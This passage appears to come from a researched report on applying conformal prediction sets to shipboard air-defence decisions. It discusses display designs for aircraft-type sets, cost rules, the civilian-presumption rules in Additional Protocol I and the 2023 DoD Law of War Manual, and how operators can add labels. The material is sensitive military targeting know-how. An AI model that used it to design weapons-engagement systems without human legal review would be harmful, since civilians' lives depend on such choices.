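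These limits assume that the coverage rate applies to each case, which ordinary conformal sets do not guarantee. Wang and Dobriban use this stronger assumption to derive their rule, then test their method with ordinary average coverage. In medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, their method led to fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, particularly where errors outside the set had serious consequences.

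Kiyani and colleagues also build the set differently. They choose an action and a set together, and include the aircraft types for which that action would have an acceptable result. In this example, holding fire is right for airliners, military transports and helicopters, so a set built around holding fire could list all three. It would be longer than many ordinary sets, but the crew would not need to choose between its members.

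### Whether all members call for the same action

The same reasoning applies to any set. If one action is best for every member, the crew can take it without deciding which member is correct or how probable each one is. If the best action differs between members, the crew needs probabilities, another check, or a rule such as the worst-case rule.

The sets "airliner, helicopter" and "strike aircraft, airliner" are the same size, but the crew could read the first and hold fire within a few seconds, while they might need the full minute to resolve the second. Average set size, which most of the experiments report, is therefore only a rough guide to how much time a set would save in combat. A designer could also measure how often sets mix types that call for different actions.

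Grouping the members by action requires no new calibration. If the true type is in the set, its action is on the screen, so coverage for actions is at least as high as coverage for types. It can be higher, because a set containing only "airliner" still shows the right action when the aircraft is a helicopter.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests a simpler rule on 15 datasets, including fraud and equipment failure. The system acts when the set contains exactly one label and refers every other case to a person. Using a separate cut-off for each class raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 points on average, and referring the unclear cases lowered the total cost if human review was cheap enough.

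Those tasks had two classes and two actions, so the two labels in any two-member set required different actions. With a longer list of aircraft types, the same rule would refer "airliner, helicopter" to an officer even though the right action for both is to hold fire. Singh and colleagues' basic calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right, but a crew with 60 seconds would sometimes be wrong.

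The groups would also have to reflect evidence about whose aircraft it is, since a strike aircraft may be friendly.

### Display options for targeting

The table compares four displays for the two tracks.

| Display | First track | Second track | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain set | Strike aircraft, airliner | Strike aircraft, airliner | Shows both possibilities briefly | Hides which is likelier |
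| Ranked set with probabilities | Strike aircraft 0.75, airliner 0.20 | Airliner 0.50, strike aircraft 0.45 | Lets the crew compare costs | Misleads if the scores are miscalibrated |
| Coarser label | Jet aircraft | Jet aircraft | Quickest to read | Hides the choice between military and civilian |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Does not favour a wrong type | Gives no hint about what to check |

A label such as "military jet" would be wrong for either track because it would exclude the airliner, which is the more likely type on the second track. The label could replace a set such as "strike aircraft, fighter" if both types called for the same action. It would still need to be accompanied by evidence of allegiance, because a hostile strike aircraft and a friendly fighter are both military jets.

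A designer could let the operator open "military jet" to see the types within it. Liu and colleagues' calculation for menus implies that this extra level would add another fixed reaction time, probably a few tenths of a second. The greater danger is that a hurried operator would never open the category.

On the second track, the two scores are so close that a small change in the radar data could reverse the order of the names in the ranked display, and an operator who glanced at the screen twice might mistake the reversal for new evidence. Keeping each aircraft type in a fixed position would avoid this while still showing the probabilities.

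"Unknown" is best kept for objects that fit none of the listed types, which a separate detector has to find. Here two types fit the data well. If the screen showed "unknown", the crew would lose its most useful information, that it needs a check to tell strike aircraft from airliners.

For a decision within a minute, the best of these options is probably the plain set, with its members grouped by action and a suggested check beside them, such as "strike aircraft / airliner: query transponder". Operators could request probabilities if the designer had tested their calibration under similar conditions. This design is based on the calculations above, and a trial with operators could still show that it works badly.

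### Civilian types and the legal rules on doubt

Having "airliner" in the set also raises a legal question. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) identifies two rules on doubt in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not.

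Neither rule fits the engagement exactly. Article 52(3) covers a known kind of civilian object, such as a school, that may have a military use, but the crew does not know what kind of aircraft it faces. Article 49(3) limits these rules mainly to attacks that may affect civilians on land, so the law of naval and air warfare also applies when a ship fires at an aircraft over the sea. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

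The US Department of Defense denied in the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its reason, quoted in a second article in the Lieber Institute's series, was that such a presumption would demand a certainty that "would not account for the realities of war". The Department did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about a target's status.

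In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. According to *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), the updated Law of War Manual recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department said in its announcement that personnel could still act on a good-faith assessment of the available information when time was short.

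The new wording does not specify how much evidence is enough. A military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute objects that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that advisers cannot say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023) likewise finds in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* that the update leaves confusion about how to apply it. The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 in the cost calculation therefore have no legal standing and reflect one commander's view of the costs.

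Crews also depend on lawyers and specialists to interpret such rules before an engagement begins. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians.

A simple way to apply a presumption would be to block firing whenever the set contains a civilian type. Suppose 180 airliners and 20 hostile strike aircraft approach over several months. The sets include "airliner" for 95% of the airliners and 30% of the strike aircraft.

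| | Set includes "airliner" | Set omits "airliner" |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 171 | 9 |
| Strike aircraft | 6 | 14 |

The block would protect 171 airliners, but it would also stop the crew from firing at 6 of the 20 attackers, which could repeat the failure on the USS Stark. The 23 aircraft whose sets omit "airliner" are at least as worrying, because 9 of them (39%) are airliners. Airliners are so common in this area that, even with 95% coverage, the few misses make up a large share of the apparently military tracks.

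A civilian type in the set is therefore a good reason to hold fire and check again, but it should not block firing permanently. Under the 2023 wording, the available information can overcome the presumption, and that includes much that the classifier never received. If the aircraft switched on a targeting radar, for example, the crew would have strong evidence of a military objective even with "airliner" still on the screen. If the minute runs out without such evidence, the commander has to decide based on everything known so far, and the set should not count as permission to fire, whether or not it includes a civilian type.

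### Answers outside the set

Requiring operators to choose a type from the set has raised average accuracy in some experiments, but here it would force the crew to misidentify all nine airliners in the right-hand column of the same table, including any that answered a radio call and matched a flight schedule. It would also conflict with a duty to consider all the available information.

Noorani and colleagues argue that because people are accountable for the decision, the machine should not undermine a correct judgement they already hold. Their method lets users define what counts as undermining. One rule could protect an answer the person has kept for two rounds in a row, and another could protect any answer the person has proposed even once. Under the second rule, if an officer had suggested "airliner" early in the engagement and that was correct, the system would usually have to keep that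 label in later sets.

A ship may never get the feedback that the system needs. In a simpler version that needs no feedback, the display keeps any type that an officer has entered. Adding a type to the set cannot lower coverage, and one extra type gives the crew at most a few more checks to do.

Officers should also be free to add hostile types to a set, since an attacker could fly like an airliner and produce the set "airliner". But adding "airliner" usually delays a shot, while adding "strike aircraft" may cause one. The system could therefore accept "airliner" with a single key press but require a reason for "strike aircraft", such as a targeting radar or a turn towards the ship. Choosing the reason from a short menu would take a few of the 60 seconds.
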